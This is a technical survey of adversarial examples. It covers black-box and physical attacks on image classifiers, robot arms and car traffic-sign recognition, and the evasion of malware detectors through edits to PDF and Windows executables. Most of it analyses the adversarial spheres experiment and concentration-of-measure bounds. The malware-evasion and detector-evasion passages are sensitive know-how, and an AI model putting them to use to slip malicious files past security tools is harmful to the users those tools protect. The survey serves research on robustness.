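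RayS, one such attack, considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with all +1s and flips the signs in one half of the image and then the other, keeping a flip only if it shortens the distance. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. Guessing at random would be impractical because the effects of random signs mostly cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image, reaching a cosine similarity of even 0.1 with the gradient (1 is perfect alignment) would take tens of millions of guesses. But Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for only the largest 20–30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above 70%.

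*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) directly compares attacks that use the model's scores with attacks that use only its labels. An attack using scores reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to 20.8% after 360 queries and 10.3% after 720. An attack using only labels reduced it to 37.9% after 360 queries. Both attacks altered images using an image generator, so the query counts may not carry over to attacks that allow only small pixel changes. Further queries made the label-only attack less successful, and accuracy rose to 45.2%. The extra queries moved the images closer to the originals and very close to the decision boundary, so many reverted to the correct class when saved as ordinary 8-bit files.

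A defender can detect an attacker who sends many nearly identical queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a detector that caught five known attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, an earlier detector of this type, never caught their own attack, which was not among those five. Detectors of this type cannot stop a pure transfer attack, because it needs only one query.

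### Objects that must work from every angle

A perturbation computed for one photograph usually fails when the camera moves or the light changes. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern's average effect over many conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. For a surface pattern T, the attacker solves

minimise over T: E[L(T, τ)],

where τ is a randomly drawn viewing condition and L is low when the model does what the attacker wants. At each step, the attacker simulates the object under a sample of conditions, averages the gradients and updates the pattern. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that many attacks also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce. The same averaging works for light thrown onto an object by a projector, as *VIPA* (2026) demonstrates.

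Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, applied the method to a robot arm whose neural network turned images from a wrist camera into movements towards a soup can. They had full access to the network and designed a pattern for a second object so that the arm would move towards that object. They started with distant views, where only coarse shapes are visible, then added fine detail from closer views.

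In simulation, the pattern that drew the arm in kept it from reaching the can in 82% of runs. A pattern designed only to disrupt the arm's movements kept it from the can in only 15%, because the pattern soon left the camera's view and the arm recovered. A pattern computed for one network also transferred to three others. It drew the arm to the wrong object 79% of the time with the original network, and between 57% and 71% of the time with the others.

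Lee and colleagues then tested patterned cubes and cylinders on a real robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each object in each setting. The arm went to the wrong object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. Under changing light from a monitor, the rate fell to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other.

Commercial products have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested stickers meant to hide traffic signs from cars. They reproduced three published attacks, computed each on two substitute models, and drove four recent production cars past stop signs and speed limit signs at 5 mph. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, each tested three times. The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. Two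 combinations, both with the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign on every run, and the other 28 never hid it. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its location, even if they had detected it for only one second and it then disappeared for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. With ten independent moments and a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, the attack succeeds only 35% of the time. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives a 65% chance of success. But memory can't be the full explanation, because all six attacks also failed on the fourth car, which showed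 no such memory.

Fake signs have done better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), generated images made commercial cars display a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of passes. This attack differed from those Wang and colleagues tested, so memory may not account for all the gap.

### Files that must still run

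Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, whereas a photograph stays intact when every pixel changes slightly. A detector's gradients with respect to its features are also only partly useful, because the attacker needs a working file with the desired features, and one may not exist. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this in their attack on PDF detectors by only adding keywords.

File formats allow some changes that don't affect how a file works. PDF readers open only the objects listed in a file's index, as Maiorca and colleagues explain, so an attacker can add unlisted objects that the reader ignores. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) compared seven programs that make similar changes to Windows executables. These files begin with a header and a short MS-DOS program that usually displays a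 message that the file can't run in MS-DOS. Three of the seven rewrite parts of this area. Another puts random bytes in gaps between sections or at the end of the file, then adjusts them with the fast gradient sign method. Others insert material from legitimate software. One keeps making changes until the file evades detection, then removes the unnecessary ones.

Kozák and Jureček also reversed the attack, altering harmless programs until detectors flagged them as malware. This worked about as well as disguising malware to evade the detectors. An attacker could use it to block a legitimate company's software or to make users distrust their antivirus program.

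In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained a software agent to alter malware so that a detector would label it benign. The agent received only the detector's verdict, malicious or benign, and had no information about the detector's features. It chose from a list of edits intended to keep the program working and learned by trial and error which sequences led to evasion. It got 12% of ransomware samples past the detector, and 8% after the researchers retrained the detector on evasive samples. Some altered files might not have worked, since the researchers could not guarantee that every edit kept the program intact.

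Attackers with more information have done much better. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on two PDF detectors that used the detectors' scores and ran each altered file in an isolated environment to check that it was still malicious. Starting from 500 malicious files, the attack produced nearly 17,000 evasive variants and evaded both detectors every time. The file types and detectors differ, so comparing this result with the 12% doesn't reliably measure how much the extra information helps.

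### Does anyone need an invisible change?

Critics of small-perturbation research object that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or take it down, which works on every make of car and on human drivers. Malware authors can compress and encrypt their code, a technique called packing, without knowing anything about gradients. Even the physical attacks in the literature are often conspicuous. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a speed limit sign, and standard classifiers then read it correctly in only 6 of 16 cases.

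An invisible change is most useful when a person also sees the input and would step in if it looked wrong. For example, a human moderator might check an image before a vision-language model describes it to users. Invisibility usually matters less for a malicious program, because hardly anyone reads its bytes.

Researchers who use small perturbation budgets reply that these budgets test a model's understanding as well as define a threat model. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons to study adversarial examples even when there is no real attacker: to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. A faint change to an image doesn't change people's answers, so if it changes a model's answer, the model must be relying on something other than what people see. A fixed norm budget also lets different teams run the same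 test.

This is a good reason to keep the benchmark, but it doesn't support the claim that a low score puts drivers in danger. To support that claim, researchers would have to test the actual product with whatever changes a real attacker could make, and the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

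## The concentric spheres experiment

The location of an image classifier's errors is hard to study because nobody has a formula for the true label or the probability of every possible image. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced images with a task for which both formulas are known. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, and the two classes are spheres centered at the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The points lie only on the surfaces of the spheres. To draw an example, a computer picks one of the spheres with equal probability and then a point on it uniformly at random.

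A one-line program can solve this task by classifying an input as "inner" if its length is below 1.15 and "outer" if it is above. No ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15 can make this rule misclassify a point, so a network that fails on smaller changes has learned a less robust rule. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the outer radius of 1.3 somewhat arbitrarily and did not explore other gaps between the spheres.

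For this task, Gilmer and colleagues measure the error set E and the error rate μ(E) on the inner sphere only. For a point x on that sphere, *d*(x, E) is the straight-line distance from x to the nearest point of E. The average distance to the nearest error is then

*d*(E) = average of *d*(x, E) over points x drawn uniformly from the inner sphere.

In their networks, the individual distances clustered tightly around this average, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of *d*(E) would succeed on about half of all inputs.

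Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors using projected gradient descent with an unusual projection. Each step moves a point to raise the network's probability for the wrong class, then rescales the point to its original length. This keeps the point on the same sphere, so its true label doesn't change. It also stays exactly as probable, because all points on a sphere are equally likely. Any error found this way is therefore on the data manifold, the set on which the real data lie, whereas a popular hypothesis at the time held that adversarial examples lie off it. Stopping at the first error gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, since a closer one may exist.

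### Errors that 20 million test points missed

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million random points without repeating a batch, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and observed no errors. This test result gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

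The attack nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a typical point is much closer to an error than to another random point.

With more training, the average loss on fresh points fell below 10⁻⁹, but the distance to the nearest error levelled off at about 0.18. Errors in the gap between the spheres, where no data lie, were also close. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest point in the gap that the network labelled "outer" was about 0.08 away on average, roughly half the distance to the ideal boundary at radius 1.15.

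Two-dimensional slices give a partial view of the network's decision boundary. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is almost exactly the ideal circle. In a slice that includes a direction found by the attack, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently labels some points more than 2 from the origin as "inner". In a slice along two such directions, the network misclassifies the entire circle where the slice cuts the outer sphere. That circle is such a tiny part of a sphere in 500 dimensions that random sampling never lands near it.

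The effect depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no visible errors after training on just 100 points. For a range of higher dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues ran the attack from 100 random starting points for 1,000 steps each. Below 100 dimensions, the networks reached a point in training where the attack found no errors. At 100 dimensions, the average distance levelled off at about 0.7, and at 500 it was 0.18. Elsewhere, they give about 60 as the highest dimension without findable errors.

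### A network with an ellipsoid for a boundary

Nobody can easily write down the decision boundary of a ReLU network with thousands of units. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also studied a "quadratic network", whose boundary has a simple formula. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b:

score(x) = w × (sum of the squares of the entries of Wx) + b.

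Here W is a matrix with 500 columns and one row for each of the 1,000 hidden units. A positive score means "outer".

Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches each axis by a factor sᵢ. Applying U last leaves the length of the result unchanged, so it has no effect on the sum of squares. Write z = Vᵀx for the rotated input. The score becomes

w × (s₁²z₁² + … + s₅₀₀²z₅₀₀²) + b.

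The decision boundary is where the score equals zero. Moving b to the other side and dividing by −b gives

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, with αᵢ = −w × sᵢ²/b.

This is an ellipsoid that crosses the *i*th axis at distance 1/√αᵢ from the origin. The rotation doesn't change the data distribution, since the spheres are rotationally symmetric.

On the inner sphere, the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients. It stays at or below 1 everywhere on the sphere only if no coefficient exceeds 1. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to R², where R = 1.3, so the left-hand side is R² times a weighted average of the coefficients. It stays at or above 1 everywhere only if no coefficient is below 1/R², or about 0.592. The network therefore classifies every point correctly exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/R² and 1, which means the ellipsoid fits between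 the two spheres. If one coefficient were 1.1, the ellipsoid would cross the corresponding axis at 0.953, inside the inner sphere, and the network would mislabel the points of the inner sphere around that axis.

With the same supply of 50 million fresh points, training produced a perfect quadratic network, with all 500 coefficients in range. With a fixed set of one million points, it did not. The resulting network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹. (A figure caption gives the size of the training set as 100,000 instead of a million.)

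### How wrong coefficients add up to right answers

The network can be so accurate because every answer depends on a sum over 500 coefficients, and on a random input the ones that are too high and the ones that are too low largely cancel out.

The central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, turns this into an estimate of the error rate. To draw a random point on the inner sphere, draw 500 independent standard normal numbers uᵢ and divide them all by the length of the list. The network errs when the weighted sum of the zᵢ² exceeds 1, which is the same as

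X = (α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (α₅₀₀ − 1)u₅₀₀² > 0.

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. X therefore has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance v = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², and the error rate is approximately

P(X > 0) ≈ Φ(m/√v),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. In an accurate network most coefficients are well below 1, so m is a large negative number and the error rate is tiny. This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text uses the variance where the standard deviation should be and loses a minus sign. Taken literally, it would give an accurate network an error rate close to 100%. For the outer sphere, the same argument applies with 1/R² in place of 1, and the network errs when the sum is negative.

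Suppose all 500 coefficients are wrong, with 250 at 0.5 and 250 at 1.1. Their average is 0.8, near the middle of the allowed range. For the inner sphere, m = −125 + 25 = −100 and v = 2 × 250 × (0.25 + 0.01) = 130. The ratio m/√v is about −8.8, which gives an error rate of roughly 10⁻¹⁸. For the outer sphere, the estimate is about 10⁻¹⁹. At these rates, no feasible number of random tests would distinguish this network from a perfect one.

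An attacker can find errors easily. A typical point has half of its squared length in the directions with coefficient 1.1. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere once that share exceeds five sixths, because 0.5 × 1/6 + 1.1 × 5/6 = 1. Rotating a typical point 21 degrees toward those directions is enough to cause an error, and it moves the point by about 0.36.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that the central limit theorem approximation may be inaccurate this far out in the tail, although it matched the measured error rate whenever errors were common enough to measure. In this example its estimate is far too high, since a Chernoff bound shows that the true error rate on the inner sphere is below 10⁻³⁰. The distance of 0.36 doesn't depend on the approximation.

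A network can also be accurate while ignoring much of its input. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units ignores at least half of all directions because W has only 1,000 rows. After training, its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a simpler classifier by hand, which computes the length of a 500-dimensional input from all but ten of its coordinates. It scores almost 100% on random points because ten coordinates usually account for only about 2% of the squared length.

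An attacker can exploit the ten coordinates hidden from the classifier in two ways. Starting from the outer sphere, the attacker can stay on that sphere while shifting length into the hidden coordinates, until the visible part is short enough to be classified as "inner". If the threshold is 1.15, this takes a move of about 0.44 from a typical point. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can increase only the hidden coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the classifier's output. The prediction-change definition doesn't cover this second kind of error, so Jacobsen and colleagues argue for checking both kinds. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) demonstrates that leaving out even one coordinate creates the second weakness, using a classifier that had perfect accuracy on random samples.

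### Why training can undo a perfect network

Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect quadratic network, with every coefficient in range. It initially gave inner points a 0.0016 probability of being outer and outer points a 0.9994 probability. Further training lowered the average loss on test points but sharply raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

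Training minimises average cross-entropy, not the number of errors. A correct answer with a probability of 0.9994 still has a small loss, and the network can reduce it by raising that probability. To do this, it adjusts its coefficients so that the sums for typical points move further from the threshold. The loss has no term that penalises a coefficient for leaving the range between 1/R² and 1.

The training data also do little to keep a coefficient in range. If one coefficient rises to 1.1 while the other 499 stay at 0.796, the middle of the range, the network errs only on points on the inner sphere with more than 67% of their squared length in that one direction. The average share is 0.2%, and the chance of drawing a point with more than 67% is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no training set will contain one. A single wrong coefficient does little harm, because the nearest error is still about 0.88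 from a typical point. But hundreds of others can drift out of range in the same way, and together they bring the errors much closer.

Fresh data prevented this in the quadratic network, and symmetry may explain why. The spheres look the same from every direction, so rotating a network's ellipsoid doesn't change its expected loss on new points. The score is linear in b and in the entries of w × WᵀW, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the score. Averaging these numbers over all rotated copies of a network therefore can't raise the expected loss. The average has 500 equal coefficients, so its boundary is a sphere. Training therefore tends to even out the coefficients when every batch is new.

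A fixed sample is not perfectly symmetrical, and training can lower the loss by fitting its chance irregularities. A million examples provide only about eight for each of the 125,250 independent entries in WᵀW. This can't fully explain the ReLU network's errors, because that network was also trained on 50 million fresh points. Its architecture doesn't reduce the problem to 500 coefficients that only need to be equal.

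### Solving the task robustly

The task has a robust solution despite the networks' failure, because the length rule is perfect. Researchers have found several other ways to reach one, though each depends on some knowledge of the task or its geometry.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, build the spheres' rotational symmetry into the model. If a classifier must give the same answer to an input and all its rotations, one training point from each sphere determines the answer everywhere on both. Two examples are then enough to leave no errors on the spheres, which training on 50 million did not achieve. However, the designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and building it in already provides most of the answer, because a rotation-invariant function can depend only on the length of its input.

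Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, use the distances between training points instead. In high dimensions these distances are remarkably predictable:

| Pair of random points | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Both on the inner sphere | 1.41 |
| One on each sphere | 1.64 |
| Both on the outer sphere | 1.84 |

Garg and colleagues link every pair of points that are less than about 1.49 apart. The inner points form one fully connected cluster, and each outer point is isolated. A new point joins the cluster if it comes from the inner sphere and stays isolated if it comes from the outer one. Moving the new point by up to 0.0375 (an eighth of the gap between the spheres) almost never changes whether it joins. They prove that the share of points on which the method fails shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and that a modest training set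 is enough.

The same distances explain why a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, does badly here. An outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points, so it gets the wrong label.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes a way to make any accurate classifier more robust. The method randomly divides the space into cells too small to contain points from both spheres, and gives each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. A few isolated errors therefore don't change a cell's label. Most points also lie far enough from the edge of their cell that a small change doesn't move them into another one. For the spheres, however, the size of the change that the method provably withstands is inversely proportional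 to the number of dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke also concede that their guarantee may be far from the best possible when the original classifier has a very low error rate, as the trained networks did.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) object in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the original experiment under-sampled the spheres. They prove that even nearest-neighbour classification is robust with a dense enough sample. The objection is correct, but such a sample is impossible to obtain in 500 dimensions, because placing a training point within 0.3 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than 10²⁵⁰ points.

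The best boundary also depends on how one measures the attacker's changes. The length rule is optimal for ℓ2 changes, but the boundary that best withstands ℓ∞ changes is not a sphere. For these radii, one construction of that boundary comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.15 for the length rule. A classifier trained to be as robust as possible in one norm can therefore be fragile in the other, even on a task this simple.

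Another possible explanation is that ReLU networks are badly suited to measuring length. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) studied a related failure on spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions. Earlier researchers had rescaled a network's training points so that each lay on the other sphere, and found that the network misclassified every rescaled point. Units in a ReLU network can add a constant, called a bias, to their weighted sums. Without biases, multiplying the network's input by 1.11 multiplies its output by 1.11. The output keeps the same sign, so the network must give both points the same label. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the bias of the output layer controls this effect in infinitely wide networks. In their experiments, a larger output bias or a larger training set eliminated the failure,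 and the larger bias also worked in a network of ordinary width.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure came from a dataset in which only the length matters, not from a deeper flaw in neural networks. This is reasonable for rescaled training points, but they did not search along the sphere for errors, so their remedy may not remove the ones that Gilmer and colleagues found. Those errors need an explanation that doesn't depend on the type of network. Gilmer and colleagues offered one with a theorem that limits the average distance to the nearest error for any given error rate.

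## Why a small error rate can place an error near almost every input

Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. Its errors might form one patch, a thousand specks or a thin band. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a revised version of their spheres paper, proved that in high dimensions the average point is close to an error whatever the arrangement. Their bound is

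*d*(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal distribution function Φ from the last section. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal number has a 99% chance of falling below 2.33. The error rate is the only property of the network that appears in the formula.

### Nearly every point is close to the equator

Any direction can be called north. A point's height is its coordinate in that direction, so it is 1 at the north pole, 0 on the equator and −1 at the south pole. No direction is special, so height has mean 0 and the squares of a point's n coordinates all have the same average. Those squares add up to 1, so the variance of height is 1/n. Height is also close to normally distributed when n is large, because a random point can be generated by drawing n independent standard normal numbers and dividing each by the Euclidean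 norm of the list, which is almost always close to √n.

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, height is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so only 9% of the surface lies within 0.088 of the equator. In 500 dimensions, the standard deviation of height is 0.045, and 95% of the surface lies that close to the equator. The choice of north was arbitrary, so the same is true of any other equator.

### Errors are farthest away when they form a cap

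A cap is the part of a sphere above a given height. By Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, of all sets on the sphere with the same area, a cap has the least area within any given distance of it. For example, a single round island on a globe has less sea within a mile of its shore than an archipelago with the same amount of land.

One proof rearranges the error set E without changing its area. A plane through the sphere's centre cuts the sphere in half. Wherever E contains a point on the half away from the north pole but not its mirror image across the plane, the point is replaced with that image. This step never increases the area within a distance r of E, and repeating it with suitable planes gradually turns E into a cap around the pole.

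The average distance to an error is the share of points farther than r from E, added up over all r:

*d*(E) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − share of points within r of E) dr.

A cap maximizes the share inside the integral for every r, so it also maximizes the average distance. It's therefore enough to calculate the average distance to a cap.

### The distance to the cap

Height has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap that covers a share μ(E) of the sphere starts at a height of about t/√n, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

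A point below the cap reaches it fastest by going due north. If the point is at latitude a and the edge of the cap at latitude b, the straight-line distance between them is 2 sin((b − a)/2). The height gained is sin b − sin a, which equals 2 cos((a + b)/2) sin((b − a)/2). Dividing one by the other gives

distance = height gained / cos((a + b)/2).

In high dimensions, almost every point is near the equator, and so is the edge of the cap unless errors are extraordinarily rare. The cosine of the latitude is then close to 1, so a point at height x₁ is about t/√n − x₁ from the cap. The average height is zero, so the average distance is about t/√n, which is the bound. Points already inside the cap count as zero rather than as negative distances, but this hardly changes the average when the error rate is small. At an error rate of 1%, it raises the average from 2.326/√n to 2.330/√n.

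The appendix of the paper multiplies the distance by √2, but the main text correctly omits this factor. The correct factor is √2 for a path from the equator to the pole, where the average of the two latitudes is 45 degrees, but almost exactly 1 for the short paths that matter here. Gilmer and colleagues also measured the distance from a million random points to actual caps, and the results closely matched the formula without √2.

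### Worked numbers for 500 dimensions

| Error rate | t | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 600,000 | 4.65 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

With an error rate of 1%, the average point is at most about 0.10 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the 0.10 bound requires reducing the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, because the bound grows only as fast as the square root of the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate.

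On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area starts at a height of 0.98, and the average distance to it is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share starts at a height of 0.10. It reaches almost to the equator because nearly all of the sphere's area is close to the equator.

In higher dimensions, maintaining the same average distance from an input to the nearest error requires a much lower error rate. For an average distance of 0.15, the error rate must be at most 1 in 2,500 in 500 dimensions and around 10⁻²⁶ in 5,000 dimensions.

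Errors are also close to correctly classified points. At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average misclassified point is at most about 0.015 from a correctly classified one. An ordinary test error is therefore a slightly altered version of an input that the network classifies correctly. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on this dataset, a defender cannot find a feature that identifies adversarial examples as the product of tampering.

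### How closely trained networks follow the curve

The bound is only an upper limit, so training could have left the errors much closer than it requires. Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training 60 networks on the 500-dimensional spheres. They used three kinds of network: the ReLU network with two hidden layers, the quadratic network, and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each kind on five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random initialisations for each size. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and the average distance to the nearest error from 100 attacks.

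All the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum. A few were slightly above it, probably because the measurements were noisy and an attack doesn't always find the nearest error. Although the networks had very different designs, their errors were therefore all almost as far from the inputs as their error rates allowed, and none of the networks could have become much more robust without making fewer errors.

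This comparison covers only networks with enough errors to count in a million samples. The network described in the last section made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. The formula would allow an average distance of 0.22 or more at that rate, but the attack found errors at 0.18. A cap at that distance would cover about 1 in 35,000 points and would have produced nearly 300 errors in the test. This network's errors were therefore much rarer than a cap's would be at the same distance, and the bound alone doesn't explain why they were so close.

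### Why random noise misses nearby errors

Random noise rarely hits an error, even when one is close by, because noise spreads its length over all n dimensions. A random change of length δ moves a point by only about δ/√n in any particular direction, such as the one that leads to the error. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, √n is about 55. The same factor of √n separated chosen signs from random ones in the linear classifier.

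Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, made this precise for a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If the noise is uniform over a ball of radius δ around the point, with δ at least ε, then

chance of crossing the boundary ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the smallest successful change has length ε, random noise of length 2ε in 500 dimensions crosses the decision boundary at most 3 times in 10³² tries. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of length 10ε crosses it at most about once in 10 million tries. An attacker with the gradient knows which direction to move in and needs only a step of length ε.

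Sutton and colleagues also described a simple task on which a classifier can be accurate, easy to attack and almost immune to noise. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres are only 2ε apart. For a small ε, two such balls would overlap almost completely in three dimensions, but they share hardly any of their volume when n is large enough. The classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Take ε = 0.05, n = 10,000 and points spread uniformly over each ball. Their theorems then give the following limits:

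- The classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million.
- A change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it on all but 2 points in a million.
- Random noise of up to that length leads to an error at most about 3 times in 100,000.

The classifier is accurate even though the centres are so close, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, about 0.05 from it.

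They then tested real networks. For each image on which a gradient attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to two, five or ten times that of the smallest successful attack. The table gives results on test images. The random perturbations count as successful if any of the 2,000 caused an error.

| Images | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
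|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give shares of the images on which the attack succeeded. For the three smaller datasets, each network distinguished only two classes, and the figures are medians over several class pairs.

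Noise was far less effective than a directed attack, as the theory predicts, but it worked much more often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, the formula predicts at most a 0.02% chance that any of 2,000 tries succeeds, but the measured rate was 40.6%. This may be because real boundaries curve around the images, or because the attack missed the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary were half as far away as the attack found, each try would have about a 0.3% chance of success, and 2,000 tries would almost always find an error.

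### Concentrated spaces

The sphere is one example of concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if almost all of its probability lies close to every set that holds at least half of it. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from such a set.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody used this function to extend the result to any concentrated distribution. Suppose that the error rate μ(E) is greater than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error, and at least 1 − α(b₂) of them are within b₁ + b₂. The proof is short:

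1. Let S be the set of inputs farther than b₁ from every error, and suppose it held at least half of the probability. Then at most α(b₁) of the probability would lie farther than b₁ from S. The errors hold more than that, so at least one error would lie within b₁ of S. This contradicts the definition of S, so S holds less than half.
2. The inputs within b₁ of an error therefore hold more than half of the probability. All but α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₂ of them, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

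The argument works even when the worst-case shape is unknown, but it gives a somewhat weaker bound. For the sphere in 500 dimensions, a standard estimate is α(b) ≤ 0.63 × exp(−499b²/2). At an error rate of 1%, this puts 99% of points within 0.26 of an error, whereas the calculation with caps gives 0.21.

(For the main type of concentrated space, the published theorem puts both terms under one square root, although the proof adds two separate roots. With one root the result here would be 0.18, which is too small, because about 4% of points lie farther than that from a cap.)

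Many familiar distributions are concentrated in this way, including the uniform distributions on a ball and on a cube, the normal distribution in n dimensions, random rotations, and random orderings of a list. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the result for rotations to study convolutional networks with random weights.

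The same effect also occurs when an input is a list of independent features and distance is the number of features changed. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 such features and errs on 1% of inputs. For 99% of inputs, an attacker can then produce an error by changing at most 304 features, about 3% of them. With a million features, the attacker needs to change at most 3,035, or 0.3%. The features can have any distributions but must be independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

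### Images as points in a cube

An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube that doesn't require the classifier to make any errors. They made two assumptions about a class:

- The classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to the class. At most one class can break this condition.
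- The density of the class never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over half of it has U = 2.

Draw a random image from the class. With probability at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different label to some point within an ℓ2 distance of ε. This is the formula as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it. The original statement has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which doesn't match its own proof.

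The proof starts from n independent standard normal numbers and replaces each number z with Φ(z), which is uniform between 0 and 1, so the resulting point is uniformly distributed in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so a move of length √(2π) × ε among the normal numbers becomes a move of at most ε in the cube. Among sets with the same probability under the normal distribution, those on one side of a flat boundary gain the least probability when all points within a distance r are added. If such a set has probability Φ(a), the enlarged set has probability Φ(a + r).

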